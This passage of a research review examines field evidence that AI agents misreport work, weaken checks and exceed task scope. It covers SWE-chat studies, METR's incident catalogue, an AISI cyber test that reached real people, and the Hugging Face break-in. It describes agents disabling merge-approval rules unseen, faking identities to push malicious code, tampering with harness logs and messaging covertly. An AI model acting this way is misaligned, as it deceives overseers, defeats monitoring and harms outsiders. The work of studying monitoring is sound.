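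Tang and colleagues could see how the problem was resolved in 1,504 episodes. The agent fixed it unprompted in 3% of these and after the developer objected in 91%. The 3% figure is weaker evidence about self-correction than it seems, because a mistake that the agent fixed before the developer noticed it would usually not appear in the data.

From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, but broken instructions and misreported work made up a growing share of the episodes.

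### What complaints miss

Tang and colleagues found about 18 complaints about misreported work per 100 sessions. Yang and colleagues read only one report per session and found unfaithful claims in 37 of every 100 reports. The two groups used different criteria, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that many false or unsupported claims go unchallenged.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a delegated task badly. In 10.3% of these, the agent falsely reported its own actions, and in 7.5% it did work outside the requested scope. The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was that an agent kept running without making progress.

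They then showed descriptions of such failures to 73 experienced users. How often the users had encountered each kind of failure was essentially unrelated to how often people complained about it on Reddit (rank correlation 0.03). For example, 13 of 16 users had encountered excessive flattery or apology, which made up only 1.3% of the complaints. Complaints are therefore useful for identifying kinds of failure, but not for estimating how common they are.

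The users also rated the more serious kinds of failure as harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control as the most serious on average, and 5 of 17 users said they had experienced it. The true number could be higher, because users can't report failures they didn't notice.

### Severe cases in ordinary sessions

An August 2026 analysis covered 8,600 coding sessions from SWE-chat and the researchers' own work. A language model read every session, so the analysis did not depend on complaints, and a second model challenged each case the first had rated severe. In SWE-chat, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening a check on its own work without permission, and 1.8% contained a severe case of overstated success. The 1.8% is far below Yang and colleagues' 37% because it includes only blatant or highly consequential cases.

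In one session, an agent worked on a project that required a person to approve changes before they were merged into the main version of the code. The agent turned this requirement off, merged its own changes, and turned the requirement back on. It told the user only that the automated tests had passed and that it was merging. The project's settings would have looked the same before and after the session, so a monitor would have needed a log of each change to the settings to catch this.

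Nearly half of the severe cases of weakened checks came from one user, whose projects had unusually detailed review rules. Agents have fewer checks to weaken in projects without such rules, so the 1.9% figure depends on how these developers work as well as how the agents behave.

### Studies that share a corpus

Several of these studies analysed the same sessions:

| Study | Material | Taken from SWE-chat |
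|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 20,574 sessions | 5,785 sessions |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | 5,851 sessions | All |
| Yang and colleagues | 435 reports and 339 admitted claims | All |
| Mittal and colleagues | 163,487 Reddit posts | None |

Yang and colleagues also found their admitted claims by starting from 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' annotations. All three session studies found problems with self-reports, but because of this overlap they don't count as three independent confirmations. The August analysis also overlaps with them.

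Anything unusual about SWE-chat will affect all of these results. Claude Code produced 83% of its sessions, and the developers in it were willing to publish their logs. Developers who abandoned an agent's work may have left no log, in which case some of the worst sessions are missing.

### METR's catalogue of incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and for deception (what it did to hide this). The scores have four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent.

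One version of the catalogue lists 44 incidents. Of these, 18 came from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents by Anthropic and OpenAI, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. The agent both overreached and acted deceptively in 25 cases. Its deception could have fooled a user who looked closely in five cases.

METR found that no agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases. This suggests that many developers would benefit from reading the logs they already have. But an agent that had erased the evidence would probably not be in the catalogue. It is also unclear how many false alarms the monitoring would raise, since nobody ran it on a matching set of harmless sessions.

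The catalogue can't give a rate either, because METR chose its own 18 cases as the most interesting from more than 100 instances of cheating. METR also says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

### Tests that reached real people

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's scope, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

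In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone questioned the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The conditions differed from ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs an error in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules. But in other runs, agents went out of bounds even though they had what they needed to solve it properly.

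People disagree about how far this counts as a deviation. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," while Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research stresses that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised. I think the attack on the software project was clearly a deviation, because a human tester with the same instructions would have understood that a challenge on a simulated network didn't permit deceiving a stranger. Mitchell's point still matters for monitoring, because an unstated limit is harder to check, and AISI could have stated this one in a sentence.

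The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Like the prediction-error monitors, this alarm responded to unusual activity and did not compare the agents' actions with their instructions. An agent that deceived the maintainer over an ordinary connection might not have set it off. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run, and is checking past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

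The 19 actions aren't independent, because most belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The rate of 10 in 122 runs is therefore a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

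Each agent was instructed to break into a particular program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through the system that supplied their software packages. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test scored them. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task, so they had not misread the instruction.

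The transcripts recorded most of this, but some entries were false. Some agents broke out of their containers and replaced part of the software that executed tool calls, so a transcript could show one command while the computer ran another. In one trial, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". METR found false entries of this kind in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%.

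All the false entries that METR noticed were small trials, and the steps to set them up remained visible. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, on the mistaken assumption that it would read their transcripts. METR cannot rule out that it missed better disguised cases. A log written by the harness is therefore independent of the agent only as long as the agent can't alter the harness. Records held elsewhere provide a check. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions.

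Reading the transcripts was itself difficult. METR's team had six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 worth of computing. It delegated most of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models that had been given the test.

OpenAI's technical report dates the first unexpected communication between agents, which took place through the package system, to May. It also describes an outage in early July after agents had compromised that system. Dubach dates the first recovered action of the campaign to 9 July and the entry into Hugging Face's working systems to 11 July. The attack ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off access.

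Scientific American reports that the agents rebuilt their message board by another method after OpenAI deleted it. It also quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who says of the summer's incidents that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored".

### Deviations that nobody found

Like the reviews of industrial incidents, catalogues of agent incidents contain only known cases. A company that monitors its agents closely may therefore list more incidents than one that doesn't, even if its agents behave better. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. This would make the lists more complete but would not show how many deviations the companies' monitors had missed.

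Investigators can estimate how many incidents they missed by searching the same logs twice with independent methods. If one search finds 20 incidents, the other finds 30, and 10 are on both lists, then the second search found half of the first search's incidents. If it also found half of all incidents, there were about 60, and both searches missed about 20 of them. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to find the same obvious cases, and it excludes deviations that left no trace in the logs.

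Another way is to read a random sample of sessions in full, as Yang and colleagues did for self-reports. An equivalent study of actions would need the user's request, a complete log, and a judgement on whether each change fell within the request. The August analysis comes closest, but it covered only one kind of unauthorised action, the weakening of checks. The benchmark rates of overstepping, which ranged from under 1% to 46%, can't replace such a study because the benchmarks' designers chose tasks in which overstepping was likely.
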